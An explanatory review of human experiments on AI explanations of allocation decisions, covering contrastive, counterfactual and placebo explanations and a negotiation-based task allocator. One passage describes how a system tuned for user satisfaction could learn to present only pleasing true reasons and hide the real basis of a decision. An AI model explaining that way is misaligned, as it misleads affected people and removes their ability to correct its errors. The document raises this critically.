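# Human studies of whether people understand and are persuaded by AI explanations of allocation decisions

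## What it means to explain an allocation, and what the studies measure

An allocation is a decision that assigns tasks, goods, shifts or places among several people. Software now makes many of these decisions, such as which teachers get which classes and which strangers share a taxi. Somebody usually ends up with less than they wanted. A small body of experiments has tested whether giving that person an explanation helps them understand the decision better, find it more convincing, or go along with it more readily.

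Suppose Mira and her only colleague, Jonas, must each take one of two jobs in their shop this week, a stock count on Saturday or a sales report on Friday. A program has a record of how many hours each person needs for each job.

| | Stock count | Sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Jonas | 7 hours | 2 hours |

The program picks the assignment with the fewest total hours. The total is 6 hours if Mira does the count and Jonas does the report, and 10 if they swap. So Mira gets the count, which takes up her Saturday. She asks, "Why me? Why not Jonas?"

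### How this differs from explaining a prediction

Most research on explainable AI (XAI) deals with predictions, such as a classifier's label for an image. The person and the system's designers want roughly the same thing, a correct answer, and the explanation is meant to show how the system reached its answer. Mira's case is different because no assignment spares both her and Jonas, so even a flawless program would leave one of them unhappy.

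She may also not know what the program is meant to achieve. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, make this central to their case for treating such explanations as a separate research problem. They point out that the system balances several people's preferences, and the person who asks "why" often cannot see what it is balancing or how. Mira might guess that the program is meant to save hours or wages, or to avoid trouble with Jonas. Even if she learned the goal, she could object to it. Perhaps she worked the last two Saturdays, and a program that took this into account would have sent Jonas instead.

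*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) gives an extreme case of this. The paper surveys explanations in mechanism design, the field that builds rules for turning many people's private preferences into one decision. In its example, three housemates share a flat with a total rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Suppose each gets the room they value, but the first housemate pays the whole $3 and the others live for free. Nobody would gain by swapping, since the first housemate places no value on the free rooms, so the arrangement meets a standard test of fairness called envy-freeness. Few people in the first housemate's position would call it fair, and a correct proof that it is envy-free would probably not change their minds.

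The reasons for an allocation can also be facts about other people. A bank can explain a refused loan by pointing to the applicant's own income, but the reason for Mira's Saturday is that Jonas needs seven hours for a stock count, which he might prefer to keep private. Kraus and colleagues give the example of two teachers, Alice and Bob, who share a classroom and must each teach for four hours. Alice cannot teach after 2pm, and Bob cannot teach before 9am or after 4pm. Both would rather not start early or finish late. The algorithm gives Alice 8am to 12pm and Bob 12pm to 4pm. If each has to teach in one unbroken block, no other timetable in that school day respects both sets of limits, so telling Bob that Alice cannot teach after 2pm would largely answer his complaint about his last hour. Whether the system should tell him may depend on whether the two are friends or are new to the school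 and don't know each other.

### Foils, contrastive explanations and counterfactual explanations

Mira asked why she has the count instead of Jonas, and most everyday why-questions have this form. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first finding he lists is that people ask why one event happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the other. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. In an allocation, the foil is the alternative allocation that the dissatisfied person proposes or had in mind. Mira's foil is the one in which Jonas counts and she writes the report.

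A contrastive explanation gives the reason the chosen allocation is better than the foil. Mira could be told, "If Jonas did the count and you wrote the report, the two jobs would take 10 hours instead of 6, because Jonas needs 7 hours for the count." *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes the point that causes which explain a fact against one foil usually don't explain it against another. If Mira had asked "why not count on Monday?", the time Jonas needs for the count would not have answered her question.

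A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the person to get what they wanted, without discussing the foil's merits. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have offered it if they had earned £45,000. The usual aim is to find the smallest change that would alter the outcome. In Mira's case, several changes would have led the program to send Jonas to the count instead. Jonas could have needed less than 3 hours for the count, Mira could have needed more than 8 for it, or Jonas could have needed more than 6 for the report. Each of these changes more than closes the four-hour gap between the two totals.

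Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) complain in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that writers often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. The confusion is understandable, because the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. Some papers on allocation also use "counterfactual" for the foil. But the two kinds of explanation help the loser in very different ways. A counterfactual explanation can give the refused borrower hope, because the borrower can try to earn more. Suryanarayana and colleagues hold that counterfactual explanations cannot offer people this kind of hope when the decision combines everyone's preferences. That is slightly too strong, because Mira does have three true counterfactual explanations, but she cannot act on them by making Jonas faster. She could falsely tell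 the program that she needs nine hours for a stock count, though mechanism designers work hard to create rules under which such a lie would not benefit her.

The foil in a contrastive explanation can come from the user. For example, the AI task allocator of Zahedi and colleagues lets a person propose a different allocation and responds to it. Buçinca and colleagues instead built a model to predict what a typical person would choose, and used that prediction as the foil. In their experiment, 628 people chose exercises for others with various kinds of AI help. Those who read contrastive explanations with a predicted foil afterwards made better choices on their own than those who read explanations that only listed reasons for the AI's choice. This is encouraging evidence that contrastive explanations can teach people, but it is less relevant to Mira, who may disagree with the program for reasons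 other than a gap in her knowledge.

### The case for aiming at satisfaction

Kraus and colleagues argue that an explanation to Mira should make her more satisfied with the decision. In their account, ordinary XAI aims to build trust in a system that maximises something everybody agrees on, such as accuracy. When preferences conflict, people don't agree on what to maximise, and some will dislike the outcome however well the system works. Yet ride-sharing and similar services depend on those people continuing to cooperate. Kraus and colleagues therefore take the decision as settled and want the explanation to leave the person as satisfied with it as possible, while taking into account fairness, envy and everyone else's privacy.

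They illustrate the choice of reasons with a taxi example. An app proposes that Bob share a 30-minute ride with Alice for $25. The driver will drop Alice first, which Bob dislikes. The app could tell him that Alice's stop is on the way and adds only 5 minutes, that Alice pays $30, or that dropping him first would add 15 minutes to Alice's trip. It could also tell him that Alice teaches at 8am and would otherwise be late, or that he saves $10 by sharing. All of these reasons may be true, but they will not all please Bob equally.

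Kraus and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage procedure. The system first generates a set of possible explanations from the features, constraints and preferences that led to the decision. A second model then estimates how much each explanation would raise this particular user's satisfaction, and the system sends the best one. To train the second model, researchers have to ask people how satisfied they are with the decision itself, under different explanations and under none. Asking how much they like an explanation is not enough, because a person can like it and still resent the decision as much as before. The questions also have to be asked in context, since "this ride saves you $10" is useless to someone who saves only time. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment.

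An explanation can raise satisfaction without improving understanding. Kraus and colleagues assume that the system gives only true explanations, and they list truthfulness and the concealment of information among the ethical problems to solve. But requiring truth rules out little when a program can choose freely among true statements. If Bob hears only about the $10, he may be happy and still have no idea why Alice gets out first. A model that learns which reasons please people will learn to leave out the others, sometimes including the reasons that drove the decision.

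How much this matters depends on what Bob or Mira could do if they understood the decision. If the inputs are right and the matter is closed, a full account may only reveal private information about Jonas and take up Mira's time, so there is a fair case for aiming at satisfaction instead. But inputs are often wrong. The seven hours may date from Jonas's first week in the shop, and Mira, who has watched him count stock since then, may be the only person who can point this out. She can correct the record only if the explanation gives her the real reason and she understands it. Her correction is the shop's only check on the program, and a soothing sentence about teamwork would remove it.

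### Five outcomes that a study can measure

Researchers who test explanations on people measure several things, and "understanding" in an abstract can refer to more than one of them. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) sorts the measures used in XAI research into five groups: users' mental models, usefulness and satisfaction, trust and reliance, the joint performance of human and AI, and computational measures, which need no human subjects. The "mental model" group includes both questionnaires that ask people whether they understand and tests in which people predict the system's output, which are very different kinds of evidence. For allocation decisions, it helps to distinguish five outcomes.

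| Outcome | What it is | A question a study might put to Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability rating | Her own report of how easy the explanation was to understand | "How easy was this explanation to follow, from 1 to 7?" |
| Comprehension | Understanding shown by correct answers or correct predictions | "Suppose Jonas needed only 2 hours for the count. Who would get it?" |
| Convincingness rating | Her own report of how persuasive the explanation was | "How convincing is this reason for giving you the count?" |
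| Satisfaction | Her own report of how content she is | "How satisfied are you with this week's assignment?" |
| Acceptance | Agreeing to the decision or following it | "Will you do the count, or do you want to ask for a change?" |

(The right answer to the comprehension question is Jonas: 2 hours plus Mira's 3 for the report makes 5, which beats 6.)

Mira could score high on one row and low on the next. She might show high comprehension but find the explanation unconvincing if she reads that Jonas is slow at counting, follows it easily, and answers the question about the two hours correctly, but thinks it a terrible reason because it rewards Jonas for being slow. Or she might find "this plan saves the team four hours" clear and persuasive, but be unable to say what would happen if Jonas got faster. She may do the count on Saturday either way, because she needs the job. Studies that measure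 satisfaction also differ in whether they ask about the decision, the explanation, or the software as a whole.

Experiments have found such gaps, though mostly outside allocation. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier work in which dense, detailed explanations raised people's measured understanding but lowered their own estimate of it. The paper suggests that people judge their understanding relative to the information in front of them, so a fuller explanation makes them aware of how much there is to know. Mira, for example, could feel that she understood the program until she saw the table of hours. If so, a low understandability rating may sometimes be a sign that an explanation improved people's understanding.

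Acceptance is also not a reliable sign of understanding. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong. This is the opposite of appropriate reliance, which means accepting good decisions and rejecting bad ones. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who made their own choice before reading a contrastive explanation felt less competent and less in control than people who got the explanation straight away, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in what they learned.

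Self-report is still common, probably because it is easy to collect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how various models reach their outputs, with and without a language model's written explanation of the chart. The explanation raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. The experiment did not test comprehension, so it does not show whether readers learned something or only felt more at ease.

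### Designs, scales and placebo explanations

That experiment used a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees both versions and the researchers compare each person with themselves. In a between-subjects design, such as that of Buçinca and colleagues, each participant sees only one version and the researchers compare groups. Within-subjects designs need fewer people because differences in temperament cancel out. However, seeing one version first can affect how participants respond to the second, through practice or fatigue, and people who see both explanations can easily guess which one the researchers hope will do better.

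Most of the ratings come from Likert scales, on which people rate their agreement with a statement, for example from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Researchers usually average the answers to several similar statements. An average gain of 0.35 points on a five-point scale would result if about one person in three moved up one point and everyone else gave the same rating as before.

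A comparison also needs a control group, and a group that reads no explanation is a poor one. If people who read an explanation are happier than people who read nothing, the cause may be what the explanation said or merely that they were given one. To separate these effects, some researchers add a placebo explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no informative reason. Mira's might read, "You have the stock count because the program selected you for it after considering the available staff."

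The idea goes back to Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), who ran three field experiments for *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* on whether people comply with requests without attending to the reasons given. In the best known, people at a copying machine were more willing to let a stranger go first if the request came with a reason, even one that gave no real information. A 2024 blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, counted 1,514 references to the paper and found many of them uncritical. The effect may be less automatic than its fame suggests. When Folkes returned to copying machines in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), compliance varied with the kind of reason given, which would not be expected if people were ignoring the reasons.

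The evidence on software is mixed. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested a nutrition recommender on 30 people in three groups. Placebo explanations produced about as much perceived trust as real ones, but with so few people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 189 people chose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Three groups of 63 practised on ten cases with informative explanations, placebo explanations or none, then did ten more without help. One informative explanation read, in part, "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later". The placebo for the same case only repeated what the screen had already shown, that filing at 70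 produces the most benefits in the long run. In the ten unaided cases, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the placebo group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. Yet the informative and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

This finding needs some care because the equivalence only just reached significance (p = .048), and of the three statements behind the satisfaction score, two were about enjoying the agent and only one mentioned its explanations. People also gave their ratings after the test, when they had already seen their errors, and those who had done well were more satisfied with the practice section whichever group they were in. Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between the placebo group and the group given no explanations. *Not All Explanations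 are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which reports an earlier chess experiment by the same team, had similar results. Explanations like "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" led to better test scores than ones like "This move is the most advantageous", but satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

Nobody in these experiments lost anything to another person, so the results may only partly apply to allocations. Shymanski and colleagues interpret the 1978 work as showing that people accept an empty reason when the inconvenience is small, but examine it when something gives them cause. Losing a Saturday is much worse than waiting briefly at a copying machine, so Mira has a strong motive to notice that her placebo explanation contains no reason. A study might well find that such an explanation made her angrier than no explanation would have.

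## How an AI task allocator answers an objection with a simulated negotiation

One informative answer to Mira's "why not Jonas?" would be to tell her how an argument with Jonas would go if she pressed the point. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati built a program around this idea, described in *Why Didn't You Allocate This Task to Them?* (first posted in February 2020 and published at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2024). Their AI Task Allocator simulates a team bargaining over tasks and proposes the allocation on which the bargaining would end. If somebody objects and names an alternative allocation, called a foil, the program replays the bargaining from that foil to show that it would leave them no better off.

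The design is a compromise between two ways of dividing work. People who negotiate with each other tend to be content with the result because they bargained for it, but they need a lot of time and must repeatedly tell each other how burdensome each task would be. A central program is faster, but people have no part in its decision. Simulated bargaining is meant to keep that speed and still give each person a reason to accept the result.

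### People, tasks and costs

The model has n people and m indivisible tasks. A person may get several tasks or none. Each task can go to any of the n people, so there are nᵐ possible allocations. Two people and two tasks give 4, two people and five tasks give 32, and four people and four tasks give 256.

Each person has a cost for each task, which reflects both skill and preference. If someone can't do a task, its cost to them is infinite. A person's cost for a whole allocation is the sum of their task costs. This is a simplification, because a second bad task often hurts more than the first. The program also takes part in the bargaining, and its own cost measures how badly the whole team performs, for example the total time spent.

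### How the bargaining works

The program makes the first offer, then each person makes one in a fixed order, and the cycle repeats. On its turn, each party offers the allocation that burdens it least among those not yet offered. If everyone else accepts, the negotiation ends. If anyone rejects the offer, the next in line makes one. If no allocations remain, the last one offered is final.

People accept an offer if it is at least as good for them as the outcome they expect from rejecting it. Predicting that outcome requires looking ahead, which the program does by backward induction. It starts with the last possible offer, uses that to work out who would reject the offer before it, and continues back to the first.

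Mira and Jonas make a small example. Drop the rule that each of them must take one job, let hours be the costs, and let Jonas bargain before Mira. The offers then come in this order:

| Round | Who offers | Allocation | Mira's hours | Jonas's hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program | Mira counts, Jonas writes the report | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Jonas | Mira does both | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | Mira | Jonas does both | 0 | 9 | 9 |
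| 4 | Program | Jonas counts, Mira writes the report | 3 | 7 | 10 |

If the talks reach round 4, Mira works 3 hours and Jonas 7. Jonas would reject doing both jobs in round 3, because he would work 9 hours instead of 7. Mira would reject counting the stock in round 1 and doing both jobs in round 2, because she can wait and work only 3 hours. The bargaining would end in round 4, so the program skips the talks and proposes that Jonas count the stock.

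Game theorists call such a result a subgame perfect equilibrium. At every point in the talks, including points the talks never reach, nobody could do better by choosing differently while the others stuck to their plans. This rules out empty threats. Mira can't get her way by threatening to reject everything, because she might be better off accepting when the time came to follow through.

Zahedi and colleagues call the result "negotiation-aware" and "explicable", meaning that everyone would accept it after bargaining, which is a much weaker claim than that it is fair or efficient. In the shop, the program proposes the allocation with the most total hours because that allocation comes last in the order of offers and Mira can hold out for it. A penalty for delay could reverse this. The published method multiplies costs by a factor as the talks go on. If each round made every hour count 20% more,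 the 3-hour report would count as 5.2 hours for Mira by round 4. She would then accept the stock count in round 1, so who works on Saturday can depend on the delay penalty in a simulated negotiation.

### Where the foil comes from

Someone who knew everybody's costs and could follow the whole negotiation would see why the program made its proposal. But Zahedi and colleagues assume that real people know only their own costs exactly, have rough estimates of their teammates' costs and of the team's performance cost, and can't think through every allocation. In their experiments, they assume that a person considers only allocations that differ from the proposal by reassigning one task.

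Considering only one-task changes shrinks the search. With m tasks and n people, there are m(n − 1) such changes, so a member of a two-person team with five tasks considers 5 alternatives instead of 31. On a four-person team with four tasks, each member considers 12 instead of 255.

In this model, a person raises one of these alternatives as a foil when it would cost them less and they estimate that the bargaining would end with everyone accepting it. That estimate depends on what they believe about the others' costs, so a person with wrong beliefs can expect agreement to a proposal that the others would reject.

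The one-task assumption keeps the calculations small, but it leaves out one of the most natural objections. Someone who says "Why me? Why not Jonas?" is asking for a swap, which moves two tasks. If everyone must have exactly one job, as in Mira's original problem, every one-task change breaks that rule, so the model would predict that nobody ever objects.

### The published example

Zahedi and colleagues illustrate the method with two people, numbered 0 and 1, and five tasks. They write an allocation as five digits, where each digit is the number of the person who does the corresponding task. In 01001, person 0 does tasks 1, 3 and 4, and person 1 does tasks 2 and 5.

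The program proposes 01001, which gives person 1 tasks 2 and 5. Person 1 thinks task 5 takes about as much effort as the other four together, and so asks, "Why not 00001?" This alternative, called a foil, would give person 1 only task 5. The program answers with a negotiation tree, a record of simulated offers and rejections that shows what the foil would lead to.

| Step | Who offers | Allocation | Person 0's tasks | Person 1's tasks | Result |
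|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person 1 | 00001 (the foil) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | Rejected |
| 2 | Program | 00011 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | Rejected |
| 3 | Person 0 | 01011 | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | Accepted |

Person 1 would end up with tasks 2, 4 and 5, instead of the 2 and 5 in the original proposal. This is worse whatever the actual costs are, because it is the same work plus task 4.

The explanation reveals little about person 0. The program compares only person 1's costs under the two allocations. Person 1 learns that person 0 would turn down two offers, but not how long any task takes person 0. Zahedi and colleagues consider this a strength, and it would suit Jonas if he wanted to keep his seven hours private.

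The tree's three steps show why person 0 would reject the first two offers, since each rejection leads to a shorter list of tasks, but they don't show why person 1 would accept the third. The published wording is only that everyone will have to accept it. The full calculation may contain a reason, such as an even worse offer later on.

The offers in the example also change surprisingly little. Each reassigns only one task from the previous offer, as if the simulated bargainers could see only one change ahead. If person 0 really proposed whatever burdened them least, they would propose 11111 and do nothing. Zahedi and colleagues note that the program does not have this limit and could propose larger changes in its explanations.

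### Does an explanation always exist?

To count as an explanation, a negotiation tree must start with the foil, leave out the program's original proposal, use everyone's true costs, and end in an allocation that costs the objector at least as much as the proposal did. Zahedi and colleagues state that such a tree exists for every foil, so the program can always give an explanation.

The paper's proof sketch is by contradiction. Suppose some foil led to a final allocation that cost the objector less and that everyone else accepted. The program has the true costs and has already searched for the allocation on which bargaining would end, so it would have found this better allocation and proposed it initially. It proposed a different one, so no such allocation exists.

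The shop example contradicts this argument. The program proposed that Jonas count the stock for 7 hours while Mira writes the report. Suppose Jonas objects and offers to write the report for 2 hours while Mira counts for 4. The program builds its tree from this foil and excludes its own proposal. If Mira rejected the foil, she would offer that Jonas do both jobs, and Jonas would reject that. The only allocation left would have Mira doing both, which would take her 7 hours. Mira can foresee this, so she accepts the foil, and the program has no reason to reject it either. Jonas works 2 hours instead of 7, and the program can't produce the explanation it needs.

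The guarantee still fails under the restriction to one-task changes. If Jonas instead asks for Mira to do both jobs, which differs from the proposal by only one task, the simulated negotiation again ends with Mira counting and Jonas writing the report.

The gap in the proof is the assumption that both searches involve the same negotiation. In the first search, Mira turned down the count because she could hold out for the report. The explanation removes that option, so she behaves differently. If the program kept its proposal available, she would hold out again and Jonas would be back at 7 hours, which would be enough to answer his objection. The published example doesn't have this problem, since person 1 ends up worse off there. How often the problem arises in practice is unclear, but a program of this kind should check that its explanation works instead of relying on the general guarantee.

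Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) later gave a narrower guarantee for a related problem. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* studies decisions such as meeting schedules, where software agents acting for different people look for the lowest total cost. The explanation lists costs of the foil, the alternative a person asks about, and shows that they are at least as high as the corresponding costs of the chosen solution. The researchers prove that such an explanation exists if the foil changes at most k assignments and no change to k or fewer assignments would improve the solution. If the foil changes more than k assignments, the person's objection may be correct, and a program could discover this.

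### Known costs, honest programs and rational listeners

Even where the mathematics works, the method assumes that the allocator has everyone's true costs. If the seven-hour figure for Jonas is out of date and Mira objects because she knows it, the program will answer her with the old number as if she were mistaken. The negotiation tree may not show her that number, in which case she can't point out the error. Zahedi and colleagues say that their methods still work without full knowledge, because a proposal and its explanation could start a conversation in which people reveal preferences they had not stated, but they leave that conversation to future work.

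*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption for teams of robots. It treats the robots' plan as the best one only for the problem as people specified it, and that specification might contain an error, such as a wrong robot speed. A human operator reviews the plan and can ask why a robot wasn't given a particular task. The system works out which alternative the operator has in mind, then reports whether it is feasible and how it compares with the plan on measures such as time. In a study with 22 participants, each of whom reviewed six plans, the explanations significantly improved people's ability to find and fix errors. This shows that a contrastive explanation can help people correct a program as well as accept its decision. The study doesn't show that Mira would be satisfied, because the participants had no stake in which robot did what.

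Honesty is harder to check, because person 1 doesn't know the costs that determine whether person 0 would reject 00001. A manager who wanted to give a friend the easy tasks could invent the rejections and present a tree that looked just as rigorous. Zahedi and colleagues set deception and misuse aside, and assume that people may suspect the program of accidental errors but not of deliberate misallocation. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that a fluent rationale can make people more likely to accept a recommendation without revealing its real basis, and argues that users need to be able to challenge the premises and see how the conclusion changes. An honest negotiation tree reflects the basis of the decision better than a free-form justification does, since it comes from the same kind of calculation. But it is harder to challenge than a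 plain table of hours, which Mira could dispute line by line.

The method also depends on what the listener cares about. Zahedi and colleagues expect a rational person to accept the proposal after seeing that the foil leads to something no better. This holds if the person wants only to minimise their own cost and believes the simulated negotiation. But Mira may object on principle that it is Jonas's turn to work on a Saturday, and a forecast that he would refuse doesn't show that her objection is wrong.

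The real Jonas might not refuse, either. The simulation accounts only for his costs, but he might owe Mira a favour or like having Fridays free. The program could ask him, but that would take up some of the time the simulation was supposed to save. In many workplaces the manager assigns the work without any negotiation, so the tree describes what would happen under rules that don't apply to the person reading it.

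Zahedi and colleagues describe task allocation as a mixed-motive situation, in which people want the team to hold together but also want less work for themselves. Most research on explaining the decisions of multiple agents has assumed that the agents cooperate, according to *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2025). That paper develops explanation methods for games in which players' interests partly conflict, and tests them on people using the strategy game Diplomacy and a three-player game inspired by the prisoner's dilemma. Players in these games actually bargain with or betray each other, so talk of what the others would do next is more natural there than in a shop.

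### When explanations get long

A negotiation tree with thirty steps would be harder to read than one with three, so Zahedi and colleagues ran computer simulations to see how explanation length, counted in steps of the replayed negotiation, depends on what people believe about their teammates. They adapted a 2009 problem from Certa and colleagues about assigning staff to research projects, and used the time a person would need for each project as the cost.

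The main simulation had two people and five projects. Zahedi and colleagues gave each simulated person wrong estimates of the other's five costs and varied how wrong the estimates could be. They checked whether the person would come up with a foil and, if so, how many steps the program needed to answer it. If the person had no foil, they recorded the explanation's length as zero. They averaged the results of ten runs for each level of error.

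In principle an explanation could have had 31 steps, but the longest had 8. Even when the simulated people knew the costs perfectly, the average was about 1 step, because they considered only one-task changes and so could misjudge where a proposal would lead.

Zahedi and colleagues expected larger errors to lead to longer explanations, but they found no such increase when they made the errors random. The direction of the errors mattered more than their size.

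If Jonas underestimates how long tasks take Mira, he will think she could easily take on one more, so he often has a foil that the program must answer. When Zahedi and colleagues allowed only underestimates, the average explanation clearly got longer as the errors grew. If Jonas instead overestimates how long tasks take Mira, he expects her to refuse extra work, sees no point in objecting, and needs no explanation. Random errors include both kinds, so the longer explanations from underestimates and the zero-length ones from overestimates roughly offset each other.

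The averages count cases with no objection as zero, so they combine how often people object with how long the answers are. An average of 2 could mean that every case needed a two-step answer, or that a quarter of cases needed eight steps and the rest drew no objection. The second would be much harder on the people who objected. Underestimates may therefore raise the average length of explanations largely by making explanations necessary more often, which is also how Zahedi and colleagues explain the finding.

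The chart also covers a very wide range of errors, running past 6 times the highest true cost. Nobody can underestimate a 3-hour task by more than 3 hours, so the combined error of five underestimates can't exceed about 2.2 times the highest true cost. Beyond that point, the chart shows little about underestimation.

In a second simulation with four people and four tasks, a person knew the true costs of one, two or all three teammates and underestimated the costs of the rest. Zahedi and colleagues ran each case five times and found that, at every level of error they tried, explanations got shorter as the person knew more teammates' costs. Even people who knew all three teammates' costs sometimes had a foil, because they could still be wrong about the team's performance cost and considered only one-task changes.

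The paper reports these lengths as a share of 256, the number of possible allocations. With all three teammates' costs known, the average was about 0.1, or roughly 26 steps. People who knew less needed longer explanations. In the simulations, moving from two people to four raised the length from at most 8 steps to about 26 on average in the easiest case, though Zahedi and colleagues are right that a larger problem need not produce a longer explanation.

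Neither simulation involved people, so they show when explanations get long but not how people react to the length. Students in the paper's separate human studies rated such explanations favourably on the whole, but those studies used two-person teams and three or five tasks. A reader given 26 offers and counter-offers might give up halfway, or might be impressed by the detail and accept the decision without following it.

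## How students judged the negotiation explanations

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati tested the program's proposals on 38 students in one study and 40 in another. Each student imagined being on a two-person team, read the program's allocation, and either called it fair or picked an alternative. Only those who picked an alternative rated an explanation.

The 40-student study came first. Zahedi and colleagues reported it alone in an early version of their paper, and the 2024 version includes both.

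### The imagined teams

The 38 students studied computer science or industrial engineering at the researchers' university, and slightly more than half were undergraduates. They worked through two scenarios. In the cooking scenario, a chef and a sous-chef divide three tasks for an important restaurant meal. Participants played the sous-chef and read that they were less efficient than the chef and might produce a worse meal. In the class project scenario, a senior and a junior student divide five tasks. Participants played the senior student, who was quicker at reviewing literature and writing reports and could earn the project a better grade.

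These students first had to answer a few filter questions correctly, to show that they had understood the scenarios.

The other study used 40 graduate students and a paper with three parts: the introduction, the literature review and the main contribution. The program assigned the introduction and main contribution to the participant and the literature review to a co-worker, a senior graduate student. Participants knew their own costs but had only rough guidance about the co-worker's, because Zahedi and colleagues wanted to see what people would assume.

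The researchers offered students ready-made foils, each of which moved a single task. There were two foils in the cooking scenario, three in the class project and two in the paper-writing scenario. One foil in each set was "optimal", meaning that the researchers' model predicted people would raise it.

Ready-made foils spare people a difficult calculation and make their answers easy to compare, but they also restrict what people can object to. In the paper-writing scenario, both foils passed one of the participant's two tasks to the co-worker. A student who wanted to swap the main contribution for the literature review could not ask for that.

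### Most students raised no objection

| Scenario | Students | Called the allocation fair | Chose the optimal foil | Chose another foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 38 | 84.2% (32) | 15.8% (6) | 0% (0) |
| Class project | 38 | 86.4% (33) | 7.9% (3) | 5.3% (2) |
| Paper writing | 40 | 55% (22) | 37.5% (15) | 7.5% (3) |

(The head counts for the first two scenarios are worked out from the percentages. Since 33 of 38 is 86.8%, the published 86.4% is probably a misprint.)

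Zahedi and colleagues take these figures as evidence that their allocations seem fair to most people. They use "fair" to mean acceptable, and concede that the answers are informal judgements that don't establish formal fairness.

The answers are hard to interpret even as a measure of informal judgement. Students in the paper-writing study were asked whether they could think of an allocation that would be better for them and that the co-worker would accept. A student who thought the proposal unfair but expected the co-worker to refuse anything else would have had no such allocation to offer, and would have ended up among the 22 who called it fair.

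When Zahedi and colleagues asked those 22 for their reasons, most had overestimated how much work the literature review would be for the co-worker, so they believed the co-worker would turn down any further work. A couple of others reasoned that writing the whole paper alone would be almost double their share, so they had about half the work. The second argument is about fairness, while the first is a prediction based on a wrong estimate. That prediction fits the paper's computer simulations, in which people who overestimated a teammate's workload saw no point in objecting.

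The study also didn't show students an allocation from a different method for comparison, such as minimising the total hours or tossing a coin. Perhaps most people with nothing at stake would call almost any reasonable split fair, in which case the simulated negotiation would have had little effect on the 84% figure.

The students who did object mostly chose the foil that the model predicted. All six did so in the cooking scenario, 15 of 18 in the paper-writing scenario, and three of five in the class project. The first two results were statistically significant. This is some support for the model, at least when people choose from a short list. In the paper-writing scenario, though, the predicted foil let students hand over the introduction and keep the main contribution. A graduate student might prefer that regardless of the hours, because the main contribution earns the credit.

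### Three answers to the same objection

Students who chose a foil in the cooking or class-project scenario saw three explanations of why the program's proposal was better. They rated each from 1 to 5 for how understandable and how convincing it was.

The vacuous explanation stated only that the others would not accept the foil and that the foil would not ensure good team performance. The verbose explanation gave the teammate's cost and the team's performance for every possible allocation. The third explanation was the negotiation tree that starts from the student's foil.

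If Mira asked why Jonas couldn't count the stock, the vacuous answer would be roughly "Jonas wouldn't agree to that, and the shop would suffer." This is nearly a placebo explanation, except that Jonas's refusal would be a real reason if it were true. The answer roughly gives the conclusion of the negotiation tree without the steps, so comparing it with the tree shows what the steps add.

These are the average ratings:

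| Explanation | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Class project: understandable | Class project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Verbose | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The students found the vacuous explanation easy to understand, which makes sense because it had little content, but not very convincing. The clear difference between these ratings suggests that they considered the two questions separately, rather than answering out of politeness or according to how much they liked the software.

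This result differs from that of the nutrition study by Eiband and colleagues, in which participants trusted placebo explanations about as much as real ones. One possible reason is that the students saw all three explanations, which made the weakness of the vacuous one obvious. An employee would normally see only one and might be less critical of it.

Students found the negotiation tree the most convincing explanation in the class project scenario, but in the cooking scenario it tied with the verbose explanation. Zahedi and colleagues write that it was the most convincing in both. In a 2023 conference abstract, they also say that users found the tree the most understandable, tied with the vacuous explanation. This is true of the cooking scenario, but in the class project students rated the tree the least understandable.

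### A hint about length

Two people can divide three tasks in 8 ways and five tasks in 32, so the verbose explanation listed four times as many allocations in the class project as in the cooking scenario. Its convincingness rating fell from 4.0 to 3.4, while the ratings of the other two explanations rose.

When the list of costs got longer, the verbose explanation's understandability rating barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.2, while the tree became noticeably harder to understand. These ratings don't fit well with the idea that a long list is less persuasive because readers may not find the few costs that matter among 32 rows, whereas the tree picks them out.

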